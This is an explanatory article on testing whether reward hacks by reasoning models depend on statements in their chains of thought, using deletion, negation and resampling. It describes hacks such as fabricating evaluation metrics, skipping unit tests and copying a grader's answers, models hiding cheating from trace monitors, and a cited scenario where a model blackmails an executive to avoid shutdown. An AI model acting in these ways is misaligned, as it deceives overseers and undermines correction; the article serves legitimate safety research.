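# Deleting or negating exploit-acknowledging statements to test whether reward hacks depend on them

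## What is an exploit-acknowledging statement, and why test whether it matters?

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the measure used for reward or grading without doing what the task's designers wanted. Language models sometimes learn it during reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's many attempts at a task and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely in future. Many of these models also write out their reasoning before they act. That reasoning often contains exploit-acknowledging statements, which are sentences where the model notes a gap in the checking, plans to use it, justifies using it or admits that doing so is cheating. Such a statement may not be the reason for the cheating that follows, even though a reader would naturally take it that way. Researchers can check by deleting the statement, or replacing it with its opposite, and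 letting the model continue from there.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a hack by an agent, a model that works through a task by running commands and editing files. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had to build a small machine-learning system in five steps: prepare the data, choose features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. It opened the script that checks submissions. The script required a file holding the trained model and a report of precision, recall and F1 (standard measures of a classifier's performance), but it never loaded the model file. So the agent made up three plausible numbers, saved an empty model file and passed every automated check. Only a separate grader, which recomputed the results on hidden data, caught the hack.

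The reasoning Thaman quotes for this kind of hack begins with what the checker verifies. It continues, "Given time constraints, I should prioritize producing a valid submission," and then proposes generating metrics that fit the data's class distribution.

Researchers had been reading passages like this for more than a year by then. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model in the class of o1 and o3-mini that was given a partly written code repository and had to get all its unit tests (short programs that each check one piece of code) to pass. In one run, the model wrote that it could define a function that skips every test, wrote out the function, and named the configuration file where it should go. It then made an edit containing the same lines. Elsewhere in training, the model's reasoning included blunter phrases, such as "Let's hack".

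### Traces, outcome rewards and hacks

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes before its answer or action. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it: the instructions, the files the model has opened, and its own trace so far. A sentence in the trace can therefore affect what comes later, but it may not, because the model can still use the rest of that text. In Thaman's example, the checking script was already part of the text before the agent commented on it.

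Training often uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result, such as whether the tests pass or the final answer matches a stored one. *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, a 2026 study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures about where this leads, noting that guessing an answer and then verifying it always beats giving up under such a reward. It adds that the reward doesn't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by searching. Such a reward also doesn't distinguish code that solves a problem from code that merely gets past the tests.

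An outcome reward can also reinforce text in the trace that didn't contribute to the success. In the standard form of Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm, every token of a successful response gets the same credit. If a model writes "the tests only cover these cases" and then passes the tests with a hack, training reinforces both the remark and the hack. Exploit-acknowledging statements could therefore become common even if they don't contribute to the hacks.

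The formal definition of a reward hack compares two rewards. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) has a proxy reward, which training optimizes, and a true reward, which is often unavailable; a model hacks when it maximizes the proxy through loopholes and does poorly on the true one. To count hacks one needs something more concrete. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied three tricks for fooling a test runner: ending the program early with a signal of success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. For a submission *s* and a set of test cases *C*, their rule is

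RH(*s*, *C*) = 1 if and only if D(*s*) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(*s*, *C*) = 1 and E_strict(*s*, *C*) = 0.

Here D(*s*) is the set of tricks that a detector finds in the code, E_leaky is the ordinary test runner, which the tricks can exploit, and E_strict is a stricter runner that blocks them. All three conditions are necessary because a trick in the code may never run, or may be unnecessary because the solution is correct anyway, and a submission can fail the strict runner for reasons unrelated to cheating.

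The rule does not use the trace to label hacks. This is useful for experiments that edit traces, because removing an exploit-acknowledging statement cannot by itself change the label.

Developers try to keep hacks from earning reward. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the model's developers tested each submitted patch in a separate environment, removed project history that could expose the reference solution, and had a second model examine patches that passed the tests. Successful hacks got zero reward. Checks like these assess the submission but don't show why the model submitted it.

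### Four things the statement can do

The agent's statements in Thaman's example serve several functions. The agent reports a discovery when it writes down which fields the checker verifies, states a plan when it proposes to generate the numbers, and offers a justification when it cites time constraints. It never admits that this is cheating, and Thaman remarks that it presents the hack as something other than circumvention.

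When an exploit-acknowledging statement reports a discovery, it contains information the model can use. In another of Thaman's cases, OpenAI's model o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It listed the directory, found an index that belonged to the grader, and copied the answers in two calls. A remark about that index in the trace would record information the hack needs, but deleting the remark would not remove that information as long as the directory listing stayed in the model's context.

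Plans can be much more specific. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes o3 planning to avoid a compute-intensive calculation by returning a special object that would always pass the checker's comparison with the right answer. Like the test-skipping function in OpenAI's example, this plan is close to a first draft of the code. If removing it lowered the rate of hacking, the reason might simply be that the model had lost its notes on how to write the hack.

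Justifications and admissions contribute little or nothing to the code. Thaman quotes one rationale for tampering, in which changing the number of iterations to improve the reported speedup is "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". An admission such as "Let's hack" is even vaguer. If either kind of sentence affects the outcome, it is presumably by making the hack seem more or less acceptable. The two might well have opposite effects, because a justification could encourage a hack, while an admission could either encourage or discourage it. If an admission discourages hacking, deleting it would produce more hacking. An experiment that groups all four functions together could average such effects out.

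What counts as an exploit-acknowledging statement is partly a matter of convention. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) gives an unusually careful rule for one of its tasks, which involves a chain of words joined by phrases. A text counts as hacking only if it expresses an intent for the response to behave in one of the ways the rule lists. Reasoning that just performs the behaviour, for instance by arguing that a link in the chain is valid, does not count. An instruction to avoid critique counts, but an instruction to avoid commentary is too general. The text must also state or imply a general policy. That last condition seems too strict here, since a plan to special-case a single test is an exploit-acknowledging statement even if the model never does it again. The distinction between stating a strategy and carrying it out is worth keeping, because we learn little about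 a statement's role from a cut that removes part of the hack itself.

### Three readings of the same trace

When a hack follows such a statement in a trace, the statement may have helped cause it. For example, writing that the checker ignores the model file may make the agent more likely to leave the file empty. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "CoT-as-computation" for reasoning that helps produce the answer.

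Alternatively, the statement and the hack may share a cause. The checking script, or a habit acquired in training, may lead the model both to comment on the gap and to exploit it. The hack would then happen even without the comment, but a monitor that reads traces could still use the comment to predict the hack.

The statement may instead be a rationalization, a reason the model gives for a choice that other causes have already settled. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) compares the trace in such cases to a "defense attorney" for a conclusion that the model reached by a hidden shortcut. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) more precisely defines reasoning as post hoc when the model's answer is "pre-committed", meaning fixed before the trace begins. In a long coding task, the model could also settle on its choice partway through the trace, after some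 real reasoning but before writing the sentence that supposedly explains the choice.

A rationalization gives a reason that did not cause the agent's choice, while a remark that merely accompanies the hack can be accurate, as when the agent correctly describes the checker. Thaman's example shows how hard it is to identify a rationalization from the text alone. The agent cited time constraints, and every run did have a 15-minute limit, but the general system prompt that Thaman reproduces includes no deadline. The time pressure may have come from the task file, or the agent may have made it up because it made the shortcut sound reasonable.

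Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, under prompts that described the three tricks. Under some of these prompts, its reasoning hid or disguised the hacks. When they questioned the model afterwards, it still identified the tricks as reward hacks, yet it described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. Hu and colleagues take this to suggest rationalization. The model probably knew that the tricks were hacks, but this doesn't establish that it chose to use them before it justified them. A model might also be led to a hack by a bad argument, which would then be a cause of the hack.

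These readings can each be partly true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) divides the effect of a hint in the prompt into a part that passes through the trace and a part that reaches the answer directly. A gap in a checker could also affect the answer by both routes. A test can then usefully measure how much of the hacking depends on the statement, which may vary by model or task.

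### What depends on the answer

People already use reasoning traces to explain hacks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a file containing the solution to a word puzzle, and recorded which models took them. They argue that the hacks were deliberate, partly because some models acknowledge the rules in their reasoning and explicitly dismiss the legitimate alternatives before hacking, and partly because a model that has hacked once almost always does so again. But they concede that one cannot always determine intent, since an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

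The traces are good evidence that the model considered both the rule and the exploit. Editing the trace could test whether the model hacked because of this reasoning. Thaman also draws an inference from what models write, finding an explicit rationale in 72% of hacks by models with visible traces and suggesting that many models treat exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If these rationales are after-the-fact justifications, they may be a poor guide to how the models arrive at hacks.

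Serious investigations now depend partly on such readings. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

Models sometimes write about reward itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed o3 through part of its training at OpenAI and found that it reasoned more and more about how its environments might grade or monitor it. In one test, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a safety board a copy. In one trace from this test, the model writes about answering "to maximize final reward" and caring only about the grade, which sounds like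 a motive. But over training, explicit reasoning about reward in the test increased while the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reason for those actions cannot be read directly from the trace, and that it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning reflects a concern with reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Their result counts against the view that the talk of reward drives the behaviour, but it is only a trend across training, during which much else about the model changed.

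Developers might also hope to prevent reward hacks by suppressing the statements that acknowledge them. OpenAI tried a version of this in its 2025 work by lowering the model's reward whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in the model's trace. The model cheated somewhat less and completed more tasks honestly, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. So a model can hack without openly saying so. But the penalty changed the model over many rounds of training, and may have taught it to hack without a statement it had previously relied on. Deleting the statement from a single trace, without changing the model's parameters, would show whether the original hack depended on it.

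## What result would show that a hack depends on the statement?

A hack depends on an exploit-acknowledging statement if the model would hack less often without it. Measuring this takes many rollouts, which are complete runs of the model from a given starting text to its final answer or action. The share of rollouts that end in a reward hack is the hack rate. Researchers can measure it from a trace that contains the statement, and again from the same trace when the statement's content is absent both there and in everything the model writes afterwards. The dependence, *D*, is the difference between the two rates:

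*D* = P(hack | *x*, *s*) − P(hack | *x*, no *s* from here on).

Here *x* is all the text before the statement, including the instructions, the files the model has opened and its earlier reasoning, and *s* is the content of the statement, however the model words it. If an earlier sentence already makes the same point, *x* has to end before that sentence, or the content will still be there after the statement is deleted. *D* is positive if the statement makes hacking more likely and negative if it makes hacking less likely, as an admission of cheating might.

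This is a version of the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) explains that, in Lewis's theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Where chance plays a part, the first need only have been much less likely without the second. Suppose a bomb explodes if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and someone turns a dial that lowers the number of clicks needed. If the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway.

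Lewis also holds the past fixed, so when we imagine that an event didn't happen, we shouldn't imagine away what led to it. Cutting a trace at the statement follows this rule because it leaves *x* unchanged. Comparing traces that happen to contain the statement with traces that don't breaks it, since the two groups may have diverged much earlier. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model that screened résumés. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already led the model to that answer.

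Macar and colleagues also define two measures that are close to *D*. Both compare the outcomes of continuations with and without a sentence. One covers all continuations after the model replaces the sentence once, while the other includes only those in which the content never comes back. They mostly express the comparison as a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. KL divergence suits experiments with several possible outcomes, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a statement encourages or discourages hacking. The plain difference is better for a yes-or-no outcome, and they use it for the résumé decisions.

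### An invented example

Suppose a model has to write a function, and its trace includes the sentence "The tests only check three inputs, so I could just return those three answers." The numbers in this example are invented.

From the intact trace, the model hacks in 80 of 100 rollouts. A researcher then deletes the sentence and lets the model continue. In 70% of the continuations the idea comes back in other words, and those continuations hack as often as before. In the remaining 30% it stays away, and the model hacks 45% of the time. The overall hack rate after the deletion is therefore

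0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 45 = 56 + 13.5 = 69.5%.

So a single deletion lowers the hack rate by only 10.5 points. If the researcher keeps the idea out altogether, the rate falls to 45%, and *D* is 35 points. The 10.5-point drop measures how much it matters that the model wrote this sentence at this moment. It understates how much the hack depends on the idea, because most of the edited traces still contain the idea. If *r* is the share of continuations in which the content returns, and returning content works as well as the original, a single deletion lowers the hack rate by only (1 − *r*) × *D*, which here is 0.3 × 35. A statement's resilience is the number of times one must remove it before its content stops returning, and a very resilient statement could look irrelevant after one deletion.

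Macar and colleagues measured how important different kinds of sentence were in a scenario where a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. When they let the model replace each sentence only once, all kinds seemed about equally important. When they also kept the sentence's content from reappearing, sentences that formulated plans seemed more important than the others.

A single rerun can't show whether a hack depends on the statement. A model picks each token partly at random, so the same starting text can lead to a hack in one rollout and an honest solution in the next. Even from the intact trace, one rollout in five doesn't hack. If the researcher deleted the sentence, reran the model once and got an honest solution, the model might have solved the task honestly without the deletion. Another hack would be unsurprising too, since the model hacks in 45% of rollouts when the idea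 is absent.

A hundred rollouts for each version are enough to detect the 35-point effect, though not to measure it precisely. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.064,

so the 95% interval extends a little over 12 points either way, from about 22 to 48. The 10.5-point difference after a single deletion carries an interval of about the same width, which includes zero. The researcher could easily report that the deletion had no detectable effect. These intervals cover only the randomness of rollouts from one trace. They don't cover differences between traces, or the chance that continuations in which the idea stayed away were heading for an honest solution anyway.

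Some published formulas need adjusting before they apply to hacks. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prunes unnecessary steps from solutions to maths and commonsense problems. For each step, the researchers had a model write replacements and continuations that avoided the removed content, scored the results, and took one minus the average score as the step's importance. This equals the difference in success rates only if the original reasoning always succeeds, which they assume. If we count hacks instead of successes, the formula gives 1 − 0.45, or 55 points, in the invented example. That is 20 points too many, because it counts rollouts that wouldn't have hacked even with the statement there.

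Even with exact rates, the researcher couldn't say whether one particular hack depended on the statement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the average effect of an intervention from the claim that it would have changed a given run, and the second claim requires stronger assumptions. In the invented example, suppose each of the 100 intact rollouts is paired with the rollout that would have occurred without the idea. Only 45 of those paired rollouts would contain a hack, so at least 35 of the 80 original hacks needed the statement. The other 55 would contain no hack, and all of them could be paired with original hacks, so as many as 55 hacks could have needed it. The chance that any one hack needed the statement is therefore between 44% and 69%, and more rollouts wouldn't narrow that range.

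### When the hack persists

Whether a hack persists or vanishes without the statement, we can't safely infer from that result whether the statement caused the hack or merely accompanied it.

A hack can persist after a statement is deleted because something else produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two assassins who both aim at a dictator. One shoots and kills him, and the other sees this and holds back. The first assassin caused the death, yet the dictator would have died without her. Similarly, a trace might contain a remark that the tests are thin and a later remark that time is short. If either remark is enough to produce the hack, the hack will persist until both are deleted.

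Courts face a similar problem. In Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States, they usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, they still hold each of two culpable people liable when either one's act would have been enough to cause the harm. In a case like that of the assassins, they hold the one who fired liable for the death and not the one who held back. A court can look at who fired, but a researcher who sees only that the hack survived the deletion doesn't know whether the statement caused the original hack, with another cause in reserve, or played no part in it.

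Backups also occur inside neural networks. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that when researchers disable an important component, others sometimes take over its function, though usually not completely. In one case the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If sentences behaved the same way, a statement with a 35-point effect would seem to have an effect of about 10 points, which is probably too small to detect with 100 rollouts per version.

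Sentences can be redundant. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning and also gave the models each sentence alone. For a film review containing the words "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote several steps that were each enough alone to produce the answer "negative", and removing any one of them did not change the answer.

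Another model, Kimi-K2.5, got 2% of grade-school maths problems right without reasoning and 96% with it, yet removing a single step changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of this reasoning helps while the content of particular steps doesn't. That conclusion seems premature, because steps that repeat one another's content would give the same result. Only removing several steps together could distinguish redundant content from content that doesn't matter.

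Most sentences in a trace may be dispensable in this sense. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, 2026) cut correct maths traces short and forced the model to answer. In six of eight model-benchmark combinations, the model needed only the first step of the typical trace to answer correctly. Hacks may well be different, since a long coding task needs more reasoning than a school maths problem. But if the same holds for hacks, a hack that still occurs after the statement is deleted is weak evidence that the statement was a rationalization, because the hack would probably still occur after deleting most other sentences too.

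The backup can also be outside the trace. The file that revealed the gap, like the checking script in Thaman's example, usually stays in the model's context. Sometimes the context also contains an earlier hack, as in a trace reproduced by Roth and colleagues in which Google's Gemini used the same hack in consecutive games. Deleting a remark before the later game would still leave the earlier hack in context, which could be reason enough for the model to repeat it.

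Finally, deleting the statement may not remove the belief it expressed, because deletion changes only the text, not the model's parameters. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) instead trains a model to forget the information in one reasoning step and then checks whether the model's answer changes.

Models can act on things they don't write down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that further training on made-up documents about how evaluations work made models behave more safely on safety benchmarks, even though the models never mentioned being evaluated. Knowledge of how graders work might also affect hacking without being mentioned, and then *D* could be zero even though the belief behind the statement determined whether the model hacked.

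### When the hack disappears

If the hack rate falls, the model may simply have lost something it needed to carry out the hack, such as a draft of the code. If the draft is already part of the hack, Lewis's definition doesn't count it as a cause, because cause and effect must be distinct events. For example, you can't write "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" doesn't cause you to write "Larry".

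A sentence can combine a fact with a decision, as in "The tests only check three inputs, so I could just return those three answers." If the hack rate falls when that sentence is deleted, the model may have lost track of the gap in the tests, or it may no longer have a plan to exploit it.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), models face programming tasks whose tests are wrong, so no correct program can pass. Another language model labels whether each sentence commits to a hack. "This is a hack, but it might work" counts as a commitment, while "the test file has contradictory tests" counts as neutral analysis. A researcher could use these labels to remove only the commitments. If hacking then fell, missing information about the tests would be an unlikely explanation, because the neutral remarks would still be in place.

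Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about networks. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" uses several pieces of information, including that the text is in English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Blanking out some of the model's internal activity may disturb any of these, while replacing it with activity from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. For the same reason, changing one element of an exploit-acknowledging statement can be more informative than deleting the whole statement.

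An edit may also reduce hacking by disrupting the trace in general. Deleting a statement can leave a "so" with nothing before it, and negating one can contradict the next paragraph. The model may then start over or produce broken code. Hacking would fall, but perhaps no more than if an unrelated sentence of similar length were removed. Counting honest solutions as well as hacks helps separate the two explanations. Suppose hacks fall from 80 to 45 in 100 attempts. If honest solutions rise by 35, the model has changed its approach, but if broken programs account for the 35, the edit may only have disrupted the trace.

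### Necessary, sufficient and complete

Removing a statement tests whether it is necessary for the hack, and inserting it into a trace that lacks it tests whether it is sufficient. Because hacks occur with some probability, both are matters of degree, measured by how much removal lowers the hack rate and how much insertion raises it.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that deletion and insertion tests are not symmetric. If an outcome needs both A and B, removing either stops it, but adding one when both are missing does nothing. If either A or B is enough, adding one produces the outcome, but removing one when both are present makes no difference. A plan to exploit a gap in the tests is probably closer to the first case, because the plan is useless if there is no gap. The remarks about thin tests and short time are an example of the second case, since each can produce the hack alone. There, an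 insertion test would find causes that deletion missed.

Inserting a thought into a model's reasoning trace can have a very large effect on its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein. The experimenters then began the model's trace with a thought about why it should leave that item out. They sampled each question 100 times per model and condition. The share of answers with the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given.

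So models do follow text inserted into their own traces. But each inserted thought contained an instruction to avoid the item as well as a reason, and the instruction may have caused most of the effect. The reason made little difference to Qwen3-235B, which still included the item 8% of the time when the reason was hatred of humans and 7% when it was something plausible, such as pseudo-scientific groups having taken up Einstein's name. It made more difference to DeepSeek-R1, but the absurd reason worked better, with the item included 26% of the time, compared with 44% for the plausible one. An experiment that inserted "Let's hack" into a coding trace would have the same weakness. It would also show only what effect such a sentence can have, not whether the model's ordinary hacks are caused that way.

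A hack can depend on the statement without the statement being the whole reason for it. Joshi and colleagues warn against a similar mistake in research on the insides of models, where people often find one component that changes a behaviour and call it *the* mechanism. In the invented example, the model still hacks 45% of the time without the idea, so something else must also lead it to hack. Even if the rate fell to zero, the statement wouldn't be a complete explanation, because the hack would also need a gap in the tests and a model inclined to use it.

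A 35-point drop from a hacking rate of 80% does not mean that the statement explains 44% of the hacking. If a hack needs two statements together, removing either one takes the rate from 80% to zero, so the same calculation would attribute all of the hacking to each statement.

### What each pattern allows

The table lists the main patterns, given enough rollouts to distinguish a real change from chance. "Kept out" means that the content doesn't return later in the trace.

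| Result | Readings it allows |
|---|---|
| One deletion changes little, and the content often returns | Any reading, since most edited traces still contain the idea |
| The hack rate stays the same with the content kept out | The statement accompanies the hack or rationalizes it; or it is a cause with a backup, such as another remark, the test file or an unstated belief |
| The hack rate falls, and falls as much when a neutral sentence goes | The edit disrupts the trace |
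| The hack rate falls, and falls much less when a neutral sentence goes | The hack depends partly on the statement, as information, as a plan or as a justification |
| The hack rate rises with the content kept out | The statement was restraining the model |
| Insertion raises the hack rate, but removal doesn't lower it | The statement can produce hacks, but ordinary traces contain a backup; or the inserted text works as an instruction |
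| Removal lowers the hack rate, but insertion doesn't raise it | The statement works only together with something that the other traces lack |

Even a well-run deletion test can't show whether a statement merely accompanies a hack or is a rationalization for it, because the hack rate stays the same in both cases. Telling these apart requires evidence about the statement itself, such as whether a deadline it cites exists.

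## How is a statement deleted, negated or resampled?

Suppose the model in the invented example has to write a function that converts Roman numerals into ordinary numbers, and the test file is in its context. Before writing code that returns three stored answers, it produces this trace:

1. I need a function that converts Roman numerals.
2. Let me look at the test file.
3. The tests only check three inputs, so I could just return those three answers.
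4. I'll put them in a lookup table.

To edit the trace, a researcher gives the model the original task followed by an altered opening of its own reasoning. The model continues from the last word as though it had written everything so far. Engineers call this prefilling, and the companies selling the leading proprietary models generally don't offer it for reasoning. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) left those models out of *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* for this reason. Researchers outside the companies therefore run these experiments on models with downloadable parameters.

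### Three edits to one trace

To delete sentence 3, the researcher cuts it out and gives the model sentences 1, 2 and 4. The model writes the rest of its reasoning and the code, and the researcher counts how many of, say, 100 rollouts end in a hack. But the model wrote sentence 4 because of sentence 3, and the plan to put "them" in a lookup table still points towards stored answers. So this test measures only what sentence 3 contributes beyond its influence on sentence 4. If the researcher also cuts sentence 4, the model receives only sentences 1 and 2, just as it would in resampling. The earlier calculation used this kind of deletion, and the idea came back in 70% of continuations.

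Deleting one step and keeping everything after it often changes little. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) lists such an experiment among its negative results. The researchers either deleted a step or replaced it with repetitions of "Let me think...", and kept the rest of the trace unchanged. They attributed the weak effects to redundancy among the steps. Replacing a statement with filler is still a useful idea for tests on reward hacks, because it removes the statement's content without leaving a gap.

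There are at least two ways to negate sentence 3. "The tests check hundreds of inputs, so stored answers won't pass" denies the fact. "The tests only check three inputs, but I shouldn't just return those three answers" keeps the fact and reverses the decision. The model can discover that the first version is false by rereading the test file. Nothing in its context shows the second to be false, although the model may still change its mind.

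Negating a statement removes the original claim and also adds a new one, so either change could affect the hack rate. Suppose the rate is 80% with the original sentence, 45% with the idea absent, and 15% with the negated sentence. Losing the original accounts for 35 points of the 65-point drop. The other 30 come from the new sentence, which the model may have just obeyed. Negation can also understate the original sentence's importance, because the hack rate may barely change if the model rejects the new sentence as a mistake. Negation results are therefore hard to interpret without the hack rate after removal alone for comparison.

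To resample sentence 3, the researcher gives the model sentences 1 and 2 and lets it write a new third sentence and everything after that. Some of the new third sentences will repeat the old idea in other words. Others will state a different idea, such as the rule that a smaller numeral before a larger one means subtraction. The researcher counts hacks separately for rollouts in which the old idea reappears and rollouts in which it doesn't. The new text is on-policy, meaning that the model could plausibly have written it at that point, whereas a sentence from the researcher or another model is off-policy.

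How important a statement looks is an unreliable guide to which statements to edit. "Let's hack" may be no more consequential than the sentence before it, and finding out requires running the continuations. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as the amount by which it raises the chance of the final answer, and reports that consequential steps are relatively rare. Models trained to recognise these steps from the text did reasonably well on incorrect responses but poorly on correct ones.

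### From planted mistakes to resampling

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) corrupted reasoning traces before models learned to reason at length. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its reasoning was about four sentences long. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

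The reasoning changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Planted mistakes gave a similar ranking. Averaged over the places where the mistake could go, they changed roughly half of the answers in algebra and 7% on the easiest science questions. The model got 96% of those easy questions right with or without reasoning, so it had little need for the reasoning.

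Forcing an immediate answer works less well on long traces, because an important sentence can affect the answer only through the steps that follow it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It begins with five digits of four bits each, which suggests 20. At the thirteenth sentence it decides to convert the number to decimal first, which leads to the correct answer, 19. If the model has to answer right after that sentence, it still gets the answer wrong because it hasn't done the conversion, but its accuracy rises sharply if it can continue. An early plan to exploit a test file could easily look unimportant in the same way, because the code that carries it out comes later.

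Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning instead of forcing an answer. For each sentence, they generated 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that began just before it, then compared the final answers. They excluded rollouts in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. Sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps mattered most under this measure, whereas calculations had mattered most when the model was forced to answer.

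The study covered only 20 traces from one model. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a typical trace had 144 sentences and 100 rollouts for each makes 14,400 continuations. A test of exploit-acknowledging statements would take far less, because it needs to resample only the few sentences that contain them. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully handle outcomes with several sufficient causes, or models that correct their own errors.

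### Keeping the content out

Macar and colleagues carried the method over from maths to decisions. Their basic measure, counterfactual importance, is

importance(*Sᵢ*) = D_KL[ p(*A′* | *Tᵢ* ≉ *Sᵢ*) ‖ p(*A*) ].

*Sᵢ* is the *i*-th sentence of the original trace, and *Tᵢ* is the sentence that the model writes in its place. *A* is the outcome of a rollout that keeps *Sᵢ*, and *A′* is the outcome of one that starts just before it. The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from", and the vertical bar restricts the calculation to rollouts that meet this condition. D_KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes. For distributions *P* and *Q* it is

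D_KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*a*) × ln[*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *a*.

To decide whether two sentences differ in meaning, a program turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when they point in similar directions. The sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median. This method is convenient but crude, because the embeddings of "the tests check almost nothing" and "the tests check almost everything" may be close, since the sentences share most of their words. The filter would then treat them as having the same meaning. A judge (a language model that labels text) would probably be safer for exploit-acknowledging statements.

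The basic measure depends only on the sentence that replaces the original, so a rollout counts as free of the idea even if the idea comes back later.

The resilience procedure removes a sentence's content each time the model restates it. The model first writes a continuation from the point where the original sentence stood, and a program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above the threshold, the procedure cuts the trace at that new sentence and has the model write another continuation. It repeats this until no close match appears or it reaches a set limit. The resilience score is the number of times the content reappeared, so a sentence whose content doesn't return after the first cut scores zero.

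The stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts from which the content has gone for good:

importance++(*Sᵢ*) = D_KL[ p(*A′* | *Tⱼ* ≉ *Sᵢ* for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ p(*A*) ].

The only change is to the condition, which now requires every new sentence *Tⱼ*, from position *i* to the end of the trace, to differ in meaning from the original.

The condition can bias the result because it selects rollouts by what happens after the cut. A model often mentions the gap in the tests while writing a hack, but has less reason to when it solves the problem honestly. The rollouts without any mention will therefore include too many honest ones, making the statement seem more important than it is. The procedure also changes the text between the original sentence and each place where the content returns, so some of the measured effect may come from that new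 text.

### The blackmail experiment

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to their blackmail scenario, in which a model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Alex learns from emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, that only the new chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four open models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. They generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge put each response into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and a language model labelled each sentence by its function.

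Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove in all four models, and their content disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, well below that of the planning sentences. In a 2026 presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues also counted sentences that identify leverage, such as the affair, among the more resilient and important ones.

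One can translate the KL values into percentage points by treating the outcome as yes or no. If the rate with the sentence is *p* and removing the sentence shifts it by a small amount *d*, then

D_KL ≈ *d*² / (2*p*(1 − *p*)), so *d* ≈ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) × D_KL).

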